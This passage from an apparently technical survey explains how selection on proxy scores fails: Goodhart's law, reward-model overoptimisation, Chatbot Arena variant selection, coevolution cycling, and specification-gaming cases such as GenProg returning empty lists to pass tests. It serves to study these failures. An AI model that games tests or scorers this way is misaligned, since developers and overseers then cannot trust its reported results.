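The size of the advantage doesn't matter in such a tournament. The circling boats, which took 26 generations to reach a majority under proportional copying, would need only seven here. Keeping the top 10 percent is faster still, because an exploiter worth 10 points always survives. Exploiters that start as one in 1,000 of the population become all of it in three rounds.

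These figures ignore mutation and chance. With random draws, a lone exploiter dies out about one time in five because the algorithm may not draw it. But takeovers do happen. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examines one run in which the 69 top-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. The section on language models that write the candidates covers this case.

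### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. People usually quote a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the ways this can happen into four kinds.

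| Kind | What breaks the link between score and goal | In a contest |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score includes noise, so choosing high scores also chooses noise | A program wins a short tournament partly through lucky pairings |
| Extremal | Very high scores lie outside the range where score and goal went together | Points may go with progress for people trying to finish a boat race, but not in the lagoon |
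| Causal | An action changes the score without going through the goal | A robot arm raises the bottom face of a Lego block by flipping it over, with no stacking |
| Adversarial | Agents with goals of their own respond to the rule | Southampton's servant programs give their points to a leader |

Extremal failures have two sources. The first is a scoring rule that is too simple. It fits ordinary cases, as a straight line fits a short piece of a curve, but selection favours extreme cases, which it fits badly. The second is a change in the relationship between the score and what it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that underestimates wind speed when the wind is stronger than it was built to measure. A richer model of the same ordinary data might fix the first problem, but no amount of data from gentle winds would reveal the instrument's fault.

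One example of the causal kind is a teacher drilling pupils in general test-taking. The pupils' scores on two different tests rise, but each score becomes worse at predicting the other. A developer who trains a model on a benchmark's question format does much the same.

Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, using Bayesian statistics. Both are right about different things. A Bayesian correction pulls every score towards the average, which stops the winner's score from overstating how good it is. But if all the scores are equally noisy, this leaves their order unchanged, and the same entrant wins. The correction picks a different winner only when some scores are noisier than others, for instance because some entrants have played fewer matches.

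The adversarial kind is defined by who breaks the link, and agents can break it in any of the other three ways. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the category is too broad to be of much use, and doubts that the original law had anything to do with regressional effects. The Lego arm is hard to classify because flipping the block is causal Goodhart if the arm is the designers' tool, but if the arm is an agent responding to an incentive, Manheim and Garrabrant would call it a "cobra effect", after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones. The mechanism matters much more than the label to someone repairing a contest, because playing more matches averages out luck but does nothing about an exploit.

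### Selection on noise at Chatbot Arena

A dispute in 2025 put some numbers on selection for luck. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site converts votes to scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $A$ a skill $\beta_A$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

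*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of two million of these comparisons and found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased variants and did not have to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and university laboratories tested none. If a company releases whichever variant scored highest, the reported score is the largest of $N$ noisy estimates, which is higher on average than a single estimate even when all $N$ variants are the same model.

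The team tested this by submitting one model twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The team was largely from the AI company Cohere and so had an interest as a competitor on the leaderboard.

How much a company can gain from this is less clear. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but report its result as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated spread of scores was arbitrary. In its own analysis, LMArena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrank towards zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap.

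The two sides are partly measuring different things. The copies' margins were about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95 percent intervals, luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would average roughly 20 points too high. More votes reduce this excess, so LMArena's figure of 11 points is believable. A 100-point gain from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65, far more than luck produced here, so most of the spread would have to come from real differences between the variants. LMArena considers finding the best variant a proper use of a benchmark, which is reasonable as long as voters reward the qualities the developer wants.

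LMArena also planned to label a released model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. If the site pools the new votes with 2,000 earlier ones, this only halves the score's excess due to luck. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, complained that the arena's first reply on social media did not address the main point, that companies can pick their best result and leave the rest unpublished.

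New votes remove luck, but they don't remove advantages trained into the model. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training mixture from 0 to 70 percent. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the arena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show a gain on the arena itself. That objection is fair, but the result is still a good example of a trained-in advantage that applies mostly to one kind of test.

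### Overoptimisation curves

A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers then use its predictions to train or select language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as this selection gets stronger in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its choices.

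In their simplest method, best-of-$n$, a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. To measure how far this moves the output from the original model's, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}, \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

They found that the gold score followed one curve for best-of-$n$ and another for reinforcement learning:

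$$R_{\text{bon}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ determines the early gains and $\beta$ determines how soon they reverse. With best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. The formula, chosen from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

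Gao and colleagues also derive the variance split from the worked example above. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent normal noise, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var(gold)}}{\mathrm{Var(gold)} + \mathrm{Var(noise)}}$$

points of gold. This fraction is always positive, so noise of this kind could never make the gold score fall. They therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then go on preferring length after it has stopped helping. They did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial strategies, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that are.

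Later work supports the general pattern but not a universal curve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-$n$. Wahi, drawing on the same research, stresses that its conditions also allow steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by recovery. Scoring errors matter only if they change the ranking near the top. A proxy that scores every answer exactly five points too high still ranks them all correctly, so no amount of selection on it does any harm. In the rare-exploit table above, skill and one scoring error are enough to produce both a fall and a recovery.

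The main addition since 2022 concerns how much data the proxy needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ such draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average, and the divergence is close to $\log n$, which accounts for the square root in Gao's early gains. A data set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers and carries no information about the rest, so a learner can do no better than find the best of those. This leads to a limit on the true gain:

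$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted divergence and $p$ the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They conclude that $K$ should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. With less, developers give up gains that the data would support, and with more they risk overoptimising.

In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of its choices. The highest true reward any proxy reached grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy this formula fitted almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.992$), but plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well (0.990), so the exact formula is less certain than the fact that growth is slow. With $p = 1$, five hundred times as much data raises the theoretical limit from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. The use of a model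 in place of people is a weakness the study shares with Gao's. Aouad and colleagues leave using real human preferences and training the language model itself to future work.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

The worked example shows that correlation with skill is not enough to judge a score by. A score that correlated 0.89 with skill and had normal errors stayed useful however hard one selected on it, while one that correlated 0.95 but had rare large errors failed in a search of 2,000. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the true goal, and strong when it does harm. Long-tailed errors make harm possible because the very highest scores then come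 mostly from error.

Light tails alone are not enough. In the example with a correlation of −0.5, skill fell even though both skill and exploit gain were normally distributed, which is about as light-tailed as real measurements get. The guarantee also requires the error to be independent of skill, or at least not too negatively correlated with it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without assuming independence.

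If no score is ever wrong by more than $\delta$, the top scorer's skill is at most $2\delta$ below that of the most skilled candidate, no matter how large the search and even without independence. This bound is only useful if $\delta$ is small compared with the differences in skill that matter to the designers. Among 100 candidates with normally distributed skill, the best and second best differ by about 0.36 standard deviations on average, so an exploit worth half a standard deviation will often decide who wins, though it can't lower the winner's skill by much in any one choice. Capping the points available from an exploit at some high number does little, since an exploiter in a tournament only needs to outscore the other candidates.

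If nobody can bound the error, we have to rely on the correlation between score and skill, and that correlation has to hold among the candidates that selection keeps. A random sample can't establish this, as the example of the rare exploit showed. In a breeding program, even a check on the current top scorers goes out of date, because later generations consist of new candidates.

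## Scoring against rivals: when more wins do not mean better agents

In the previous section's worked examples, a candidate's score did not depend on who else was in the population. When candidates play one another, the score depends on the opponents, and selection keeps changing them. A program can start winning more often because it has improved or because its current rivals happen to be easier for it to beat, and its win rate alone doesn't show which.

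### Two ways to measure a player

Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026), in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, keep two measurements apart. Let $m(a_i, a_j)$ be the score, between 0 and 1, that agent $i$ can expect in a match against agent $j$. The relative fitness of agent $i$ is its average score against a sample $O_i$ of its current rivals:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|O_i|} \sum_{j \in O_i} m(a_i, a_j)$$

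Its reference performance is its average score against a panel $B$, which the experimenters fix at the start and never use for selection:

$$\theta_i = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} m(a_i, b)$$

If one side's gain is the other's loss, the two scores in a match add up to 1. When everyone plays everyone, the average relative fitness is exactly 0.5 in every generation, whether the players are beginners or masters. An individual's relative fitness is no better evidence of progress, because a player that never changes falls in the ranking when its rivals improve and rises when they get worse. In negotiation, where both sides can gain from a deal, the average can move, but a rise may mean only that the current agents have become easier to deal with.

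Scoring agents against a fixed panel solves this problem, but the population's average score can still mislead. Suppose three starting agents score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 against the panel, an average of 0.6. Replacing the weakest with a copy of the strongest raises the average to 0.73, and doing it again raises it to 0.8, although no agent has learned anything. Chong and colleagues therefore count a run as training only if the final average is higher than the best starting agent's score, because replacing weak agents with copies of stronger ones can't raise the average above that score.

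They also work out how much each process contributes. In every generation their algorithm adds $k$ children to a population of $N$ and removes $k$ agents, usually weak ones. Each child starts from a recipient $b$, drawn at random, and should take on some of the behaviour of a donor $d$, usually a fitter agent. The expected change in the panel average is

$$\Delta \bar\theta = \frac{k}{N}\left[\mathrm{E}[\tau(\theta_d - \theta_b)] + \mu - \frac{2}{N+1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, \theta_i)\right]$$

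which is exact for $k = 1$ and approximate otherwise. Here $\tau$ is the fraction of the difference between donor and recipient that the child really inherits, $\mu$ is the average effect of the copying itself, such as rewording, and $r_i$ is an agent's rank by relative fitness, with 1 the best. The covariance is negative when agents that beat their rivals also do well against the panel. The last term then raises the average even if $\tau$ and $\mu$ are both zero. As in Price's equation, selection and transmission are separate terms, and a rising average could come from either.

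### A negotiation experiment

The agents in the experiment were copies of one small language model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, with different prompts. Two agents had six messages to divide a patent, a territory and a staffing decision, which had different private values for each side. Each agent's score was the share of its total value that it secured, or zero if the two failed to agree. The starting population was twelve prompts of one or two sentences, ranging from hard-liners to conceders, and six of these also formed the panel. Each run lasted 40 generations, and each generation added two children and removed two prompts.

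Before running any evolution, Chong and colleagues tested how well four methods of merging prompts pass on behaviour. They recorded what each agent did in eight scripted situations and placed each child on a line from its recipient (0) to its donor (1). They measured how much further the child moved toward the donor when they requested 30 percent of the donor's behaviour than when they requested none.

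| Merge method | How it makes a child | Extra movement towards donor | Verdict | Final panel average | Runs above the best starting prompt (0.771) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic append | Keeps the recipient's prompt and adds short rules based on the donor's replies | 0.33 | Admitted | 0.850 | 3 of 3 |
| Constrained rewrite | Rewrites the prompt but keeps any text it doesn't replace | 0.40 | Admitted | Not run | Not run |
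| Template append | Keeps the recipient's prompt and pastes in the donor's replies | 0.35, then 0.23 on a retest | Undetermined | 0.835 | 3 of 3 |
| Free rewrite | Writes a whole new prompt | 0.10 | Rejected | 0.738 | 0 of 3 |

The comparison with a request of zero was essential, because free rewriting still moved the child 30 percent of the way to the donor. It moved the child 39 percent of the way when the model couldn't see the donor, so the cause was paraphrasing rather than inheritance.

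Under free rewriting, the panel average rose from 0.66 to 0.738, which would have looked like successful training on a graph. But no run reached the score of the best starting prompt, and children scored slightly worse on average than their recipients, so the rise came from elimination. With tactic append, children scored on average 0.028 higher than their recipients. Chong and colleagues note that some well-known methods for evolving prompts, including EvoPrompt and PromptBreeder, also have a model write a complete new prompt from the parents' text. If those methods pass on behaviour as poorly, selecting good parents does little to improve the children.

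This evidence is narrow because it comes from one small model, one task and three runs per method. The team didn't compare competition with a fixed test, so the results don't show whether competition trains agents faster. With both append methods, five to ten of the twelve agents were copies of another by the last generation. An agent could also raise its average with tricks that work only on the panel's six prompts.

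### How arms races fail

Researchers who pit evolving populations against each other hope to start an arms race. In a 1997 paper, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew described this in terms of hosts and parasites. When the parasites find a way to win, the hosts face a harder problem, and once the hosts solve it, the parasites face a harder one in turn. This process commonly goes wrong in four ways.

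One reason more wins may not mean better agents is cycling. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano (1998) evolved two populations of 100 simulated robots for 100 generations. The predators had a camera, and the prey had none but could move twice as fast. A predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 50 seconds and 0 if it didn't, and the prey scored the reverse. The best 20 robots in each population had five offspring each.

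To check for progress, Nolfi and Floreano played the best robot of each generation against the best opponent of every generation, a method they call a master tournament. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller had introduced a similar check in 1995, using only opponents from earlier generations. Averaged over ten runs, the robots' performance did not rise, and good phases gave way to sudden drops. In a true arms race, each predator would catch all the prey of earlier generations.

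A cycle needs only two strategies on each side. Suppose predator strategy A1 beats prey strategy B1. The prey find B2, which beats A1, and the predators respond with A2, which beats B2. If B1 beats A2, the prey go back to B1, the predators go back to A1, and the sequence starts again. Each change improves performance against the current opponents. When the old strategies are only a few mutations away, evolving them again is easier than evolving new ones. Nolfi and Floreano's predators switched back and forth between two kinds of strategy, even though each robot faced champions from the ten previous generations.

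A second failure, disengagement, happens when one side gets too far ahead. Suppose two prey have true escape rates of 1 and 2 percent, and each plays ten matches. There is a 74 percent chance that neither escapes even once, so selection usually has no basis for favoring the better one. Miconi and Channon (2006), in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, encountered a severe case with simulated creatures competing to grab a box. Once every member of one population could beat every member of the other, the losing side evolved at random.

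Miconi and Channon fixed disengagement by comparing two members of the same population against the same opponent, using a continuous score so that a narrow loss counted for more than a heavy one. A later section covers repairs like this one, which change the scorer. They also point out that in nature a species that can't beat any of its rivals goes extinct. Disengagement is therefore part of natural coevolution, and they argue that designers who want to avoid it should not copy nature too closely.

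Stable mediocrity is the opposite case, in which neither side gets ahead. Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack wrote about "mediocre stable states" in 1998, and *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) cites them on the danger that both sides stop innovating. The iterated prisoner's dilemma gives a simple example. In a population of programs that always defect, each earns 200 points in a match of 200 rounds, whereas mutual cooperation would earn each 600. A single tit-for-tat program among 99 defectors would total 19,701 points against 19,804 for each defector, so selection would remove it. Two among 98 defectors would total 20,102 each against 19,808, so tit-for-tat could spread only if a second such program appeared before selection removed the first.

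The fourth failure is overspecialisation. Miconi and Channon describe candidates that become highly refined against their current rivals, then lose to a trivial opponent that poses a different problem. Specialising may even be the better strategy under relative fitness. Nolfi and Floreano argue that a robot sometimes does better with a simple strategy that its descendants can easily modify than with a complex one that works against many kinds of opponent. Designers who want a generally good robot can't rely on selection to favour one, because a candidate gets no credit for beating rivals it never meets.

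### What a rating hides

Ratings reduce many results to one number per player, so they can't represent cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. All three win half their matches and get the same rating, which implies even odds in every match, although one player in each pairing has a 70 percent chance of winning.

Now enter a second copy of B. If everyone plays everyone equally often, the win rates become:

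| Player | Win rate with one B | Win rate with two Bs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $(0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 57\%$ |
| B (each copy) | 50% | $(0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7)/3 = 50\%$ |
| C | 50% | $(0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 43\%$ |

A now leads, although no agent has changed how it plays. If we fit the Bradley–Terry model from the previous section to these results, it rates A about 70 points above C on the scale used for chess. That gap predicts that A will beat C in 60 percent of their matches, but A loses 70 percent of them. With ten copies of B, A's win rate would be 66 percent. In an evolving population, nobody has to enter the copies, because selection copies successful agents.

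David Balduzzi and colleagues gave a way to separate the two kinds of result in papers from 2018 and 2019. For each pair of players, take the log-odds $L_{ij} = \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}}$, where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that $i$ beats $j$. Then average each player's row over all $n$ players, including a zero for the player against itself:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j L_{ij}, \qquad L_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}$$

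The difference $r_i - r_j$ is the transitive part, which a rating can express. The remainder $c_{ij}$ is the cyclic part, which sums to zero across each player's opponents, so gains against some are offset by losses against others. A player that learns to beat the current best player has improved if the game is purely transitive, but if the game is purely cyclic, it has only changed which opponents it beats.

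For A, B and C, every $r_i$ is zero and the game is entirely cyclic. When the second B is added, the formula gives A 0.21, each B zero and C −0.21. The transitive part then puts A ahead of C by 0.42, but the true log-odds are −0.85, so the cyclic part must be −1.27. Adding a duplicate therefore changes the split between the two parts. The 2018 paper proposed weighting opponents by an equilibrium of the game, a mixture of players that no single player can beat on average. The two Bs then share the one-third weight that the single B had, and all four players again average 50 percent.

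### Choosing the opponents

*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) attributes many of these failures to the lack of a stable but improving standard for evaluation. An opponent archive is a common way to supply one. In the simplest version, Rosin and Belew's "hall of fame", the algorithm stores the best candidate of every generation and tests new candidates against a random sample of them. A strategy that beats the current champion but loses to older ones no longer gets a high score, so selection rewards cycling less.

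But as a hall of fame grows, selection depends more and more on the history of that particular run. In generation 100, a random draw from the hall of fame produces the latest champion only 1 percent of the time. According to Miconi and Channon, Nolfi and Floreano found that robots evolved with a hall of fame were better at beating their own ancestors, but in the more complex settings they lost more often than they won against robots evolved without one.

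This result shows why it is useful to distinguish three kinds of progress, as Miconi has proposed. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress means doing better against past ones, and global progress means doing better against all possible ones. An archive selects directly for historical progress and can only be expected to bring global progress as a by-product. (A later section covers strong self-play systems that lost to opponents unlike any in their training.)

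*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) compares four algorithms for evolving predators and prey. Three use archives: a hall of fame, a version that caps the archive at 25,000 opponents and discards weak ones, and a version in which ten separate populations fill a shared archive. The fourth, Generalist, has no archive. It keeps 80 predators and 80 prey and repeats the following steps for each side every 20 generations.

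1. Pick ten parents at random, and the ten opponents that do best against them.
2. Evolve copies of the ten parents against those ten opponents.
3. Test the copies against all 80 opponents.
4. Replace the worst parents, but only with copies that outperform them.

Step 3 catches changes that help against the ten training opponents but hurt against the other 70. All four algorithms made global progress in the long run, but they differed widely in speed and in how often the robots got worse. Generalist did best, but Nolfi had helped devise it, so a test by another group would be useful. Nolfi and Pagliuca did not test an obvious alternative, random opponents, which are always new but never get stronger. They cite earlier work by others in which training against random opponents produced much weaker players than training against an archive.

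Rosin and Belew also changed what a win is worth. Under their competitive fitness sharing, each opponent is worth one point, divided equally among all the candidates that beat it. Suppose nine of ten candidates each beat opponents X and Y, while the tenth beats only Z, which no other candidate beats. A plain count of wins gives the nine two points each and the tenth one. Sharing gives the nine $\frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{9} \approx 0.22$ each and the tenth 1. The higher score keeps the tenth candidate's rare skill in the population long enough for other candidates to combine it with their own, though the tenth is still a poor player overall.

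DeepMind built a league of opponents for AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. The league trained main agents, which were the intended product, alongside two kinds of exploiter. Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. An exploiter doesn't have to be a good player in general. Copies of all three types stayed in the league as opponents. The main agents met difficult opponents more often, under a rule that weights each opponent by $(1 - x)^p$, where $x$ is the fraction of matches the agent wins against it. With $p = 2$, an agent that beats three opponents 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time would spend 1, 23 and 76 percent of its matches on them. In DeepMind's own comparison, plain self-play also produced a high rating, but those agents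 were more likely to forget how to beat earlier versions.

In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), an algorithm that calculates which mixture of opponents to train against. It plays all its stored policies against each other, solves the table of results for an equilibrium mixture, trains a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture, and adds the new policy to the store. In the example of A, B and C, the equilibrium gives each a third of the matches. C would win 70 percent against A alone, but only 50 percent against the mixture, so an agent gains nothing by cycling through the three again. Filling in the table takes many matches, because every new policy has to play all the others.

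### Keeping different candidates alive

An archive of near-identical champions is not much better than one champion, so several methods reward being different. Novelty search, from a 2011 paper by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, drops the score altogether. It favours a candidate whose behaviour $x$ is far, on average, from the $k$ most similar behaviours $y_1, \dots, y_k$ seen so far:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, y_i)$$

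Novelty search selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. In a hard maze where heading straight for the goal leads into dead ends, it succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while selection for getting close to the goal succeeded in three. But someone has to decide which differences in behaviour count, and a very novel candidate can still be useless.

Quality-diversity methods combine novelty with a score. MAP-Elites, the algorithm that produced the elbow-walking robot, sorts candidates into a grid by behaviour and lets each compete only with others in its cell. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used it to evolve programs for the game Core War. After filling some cells with initial programs, its version repeats four steps.

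1. Choose a program at random from the grid.
2. Ask a language model to modify it in a way that might improve it.
3. Run the new program to find its fitness, how many parallel processes it starts, and how much of the memory it uses.
4. Find the cell for that number of processes and that much memory, and put the program there if the cell is empty or its occupant is less fit.

Sorting programs into cells by behaviour lets a mediocre program with unusual behaviour survive, and it may lead to a good one later. When Kumar and colleagues put every program into a single cell, so that only the fittest survived, the search did significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

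### Digital Red Queen

Core War dates from 1984. Players write short programs, called warriors, in a simple assembly language, and a simulator runs them together in a circular memory of 8,000 cells. The memory doesn't separate code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponents' instructions or its own. The goal is to make the opponents crash and be the last warrior running.

In a battle of $N$ warriors, the fitness function divides $N$ points evenly over the length of the simulation and shares each moment's points among the warriors still running. If two warriors both survive to the end, each gets 1 point. If one kills the other halfway through, the winner gets 1.5 and the loser gets 0.5. Kumar and colleagues count a warrior as defeating another if it gets more points when the two fight alone.

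Their first experiment was ordinary evolution against a fixed target. For each of 294 human-written warriors, the algorithm evolved a program over 1,000 steps to beat it, with the small language model GPT-4.1 mini writing the changes. Of the human warriors, 89.1 percent lost to at least one evolved program, and 96.3 percent lost to or tied with at least one. But a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9 percent of them on average. The higher figures are less impressive because each human warrior had faced a program evolved specifically to beat it. Evolution still added a lot to what the language model could write unaided, since without evolution the model's programs beat only 1.7 percent of the human warriors on average.

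In the second experiment, the opponents changed from round to round. Each of 96 runs began with a different human warrior. The algorithm evolved a program to beat it in the first round, then in each later round evolved a new program to beat the champions of the previous $K$ rounds, all fighting in the same memory. Old champions stayed fixed. The team then measured generality, the share of 317 human warriors that a program beat or tied one on one.

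Generality rose over the rounds for every history length, including $K = 1$, where each champion faced only its immediate predecessor. One of the best programs beat 80 percent of the human warriors and beat or tied 85 percent. Apart from the one that started each run, the human warriors played no part in selection, so this is good evidence that the programs got better against more than the opponents in their own run.

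A longer history did reduce cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted every set of three champions in which $a$ beat $b$, $b$ beat $c$ and $c$ beat $a$. Going from $K = 1$ to $K = 10$ cut the total by 77 percent. That doesn't prove that the longer history made better programs. The rise in generality at $K = 1$ suggests that a population can improve while still producing many cycles, so generality and cycling need to be measured separately.

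Champions from different runs also became more alike in their results against the human warriors, though not in their source code. Within a run, changes should slow down because each new champion is a smaller part of a growing set of opponents, but this doesn't explain the convergence between independent runs, which share no champions. The team compares the pattern to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The trend is weak and appears only in statistics over many runs. The fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

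### Do tournaments make agents alike?

In Core War, programs from separate runs drifted towards similar results. Competitors can become alike much faster when they can read each other's code. In *CATArena*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write programs for four competitive games and two optimisation tasks, then revise those programs over four rounds. Between rounds, each agent could see the match logs, the rankings and the other agents' programs.

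Fu and colleagues report that competitive tasks made the agents more alike, while optimisation tasks made them less alike. They measured this by correlating the round number with the spread of the agents' scores. A negative correlation means the scores moved closer together.

| Task | Correlation between round and spread of scores |
|---|---|
| Bridge | −0.82 |
| Texas Hold'em | −0.81 |
| Gomoku (five in a row) | −0.05 |
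| Chess | +0.55 |
| Speeding up existing software | +0.20 |
| Writing efficient algorithms | +0.42 |

The claim is broader than these figures support. The scores clearly converged in the two card games, barely converged in Gomoku, and diverged in chess. If each correlation was calculated from the four rounds of the main experiment, it would need a magnitude of about 0.95 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and none reaches that. Equal scores also don't imply similar play, since A, B and C have equal scores but quite different strategies.

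Fu and colleagues found more direct evidence of copying when they compared how programs behaved in the final stages of games. In Hold'em, the agents built on DeepSeek and Doubao abandoned their own approach in the second round and imitated a rival. Fu and colleagues think scores converge because weaker agents imitate successful code. But seeing rivals' code didn't always help. In the second round of Gomoku, Claude's program scored 0.95 when the agent had access to the other programs and 0.52 when it had only its own logs, while Gemini's scored 0.12 with access and 0.79 without.

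Copying also affects what the benchmark's scores mean. For competitive tasks, CATArena rates a program by its average win rate against every version that any agent wrote in any round. If several agents adopt the leader's strategy, the pool fills with near-copies of it, and a program that happens to beat that strategy scores higher, just as A gained from the second B.

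## Wins through flaws in the rules or the software

A candidate can also win because the contest has a flaw. Researchers have encountered such flaws since at least the early 1980s. Lehman and colleagues collected many of the best-known cases from the people whose experiments went wrong. The cases below are grouped by which part of the contest was flawed, since that usually determines what researchers have to fix.

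### Gaps in the definition of the score

In 1994 the graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. He wanted them to learn to walk or crawl, and scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault, which carried them farther.

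Tall creatures could score well just by falling over. If a uniform tower of height $h$ tips over without sliding, its centre lands about $h/2$ from where it started, so its average speed over ten seconds is about $h/20$. A ten-metre tower therefore scores about half a metre per second without any coordinated movement, and a taller one scores more. To prevent this, Sims let each creature use up the energy of its starting position before any movement counted.

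Peter Krcah later used a different simulator to breed creatures that jump. His first score was the greatest height reached by the creature's centre of gravity. It mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but also some tall towers that stood still. He then scored the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest, so a motionless tower scored nothing. Some of the next creatures were extremely tall and appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. When Krcah watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot up into the air.

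Both scores followed one point of the body, so a creature could raise that point while the rest stayed down. A score closer to the intended task would be

$$\max_t \min_b h_b(t)$$

where $h_b(t)$ is the height of block $b$ at time $t$. It is high only if every block is well off the ground at the same moment. That would have ruled out the tower and made the pole's trick nearly worthless, though it might have had a gap of its own.

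GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving them, and it scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, not whether they were the same numbers the program had received. GenProg's winning repair always returned an empty list, which passed because it has no items out of order. In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

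According to Lehman and colleagues, GenProg produced working repairs once its users changed the fitness function or banned certain behaviour. The condition missing from a specification is often something an expert would never think to write down. One evolved lens system met the formal specification and was twice as good as two designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

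### Bugs in a simulator or a game

In the cases above, the software did what its programmers intended, but Sims ran into a bug when he evolved swimmers. His simulator used Euler's method, which advances the simulation in short time steps and assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. Some creatures twitched small body parts very fast and shot through the water at impossible speeds.

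The simplest system with the same fault is a weight on a spring. If it swings at angular frequency $\omega$, each step of the basic Euler method multiplies its energy by

$$1 + (\omega\,\Delta t)^2$$

when the energy should stay the same. With $\omega\,\Delta t = 0.01$, the error is 0.01 percent per step, and hardly anyone would notice. A movement ten times faster gains 1 percent per step, which nearly triples its energy in 100 steps. Ordinary swimming would therefore have looked right to anyone testing the simulator. After Sims patched this bug and another in the code for collisions, the creatures evolved ways of moving that respected physics.

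Lehman and colleagues describe several more cases of this kind:

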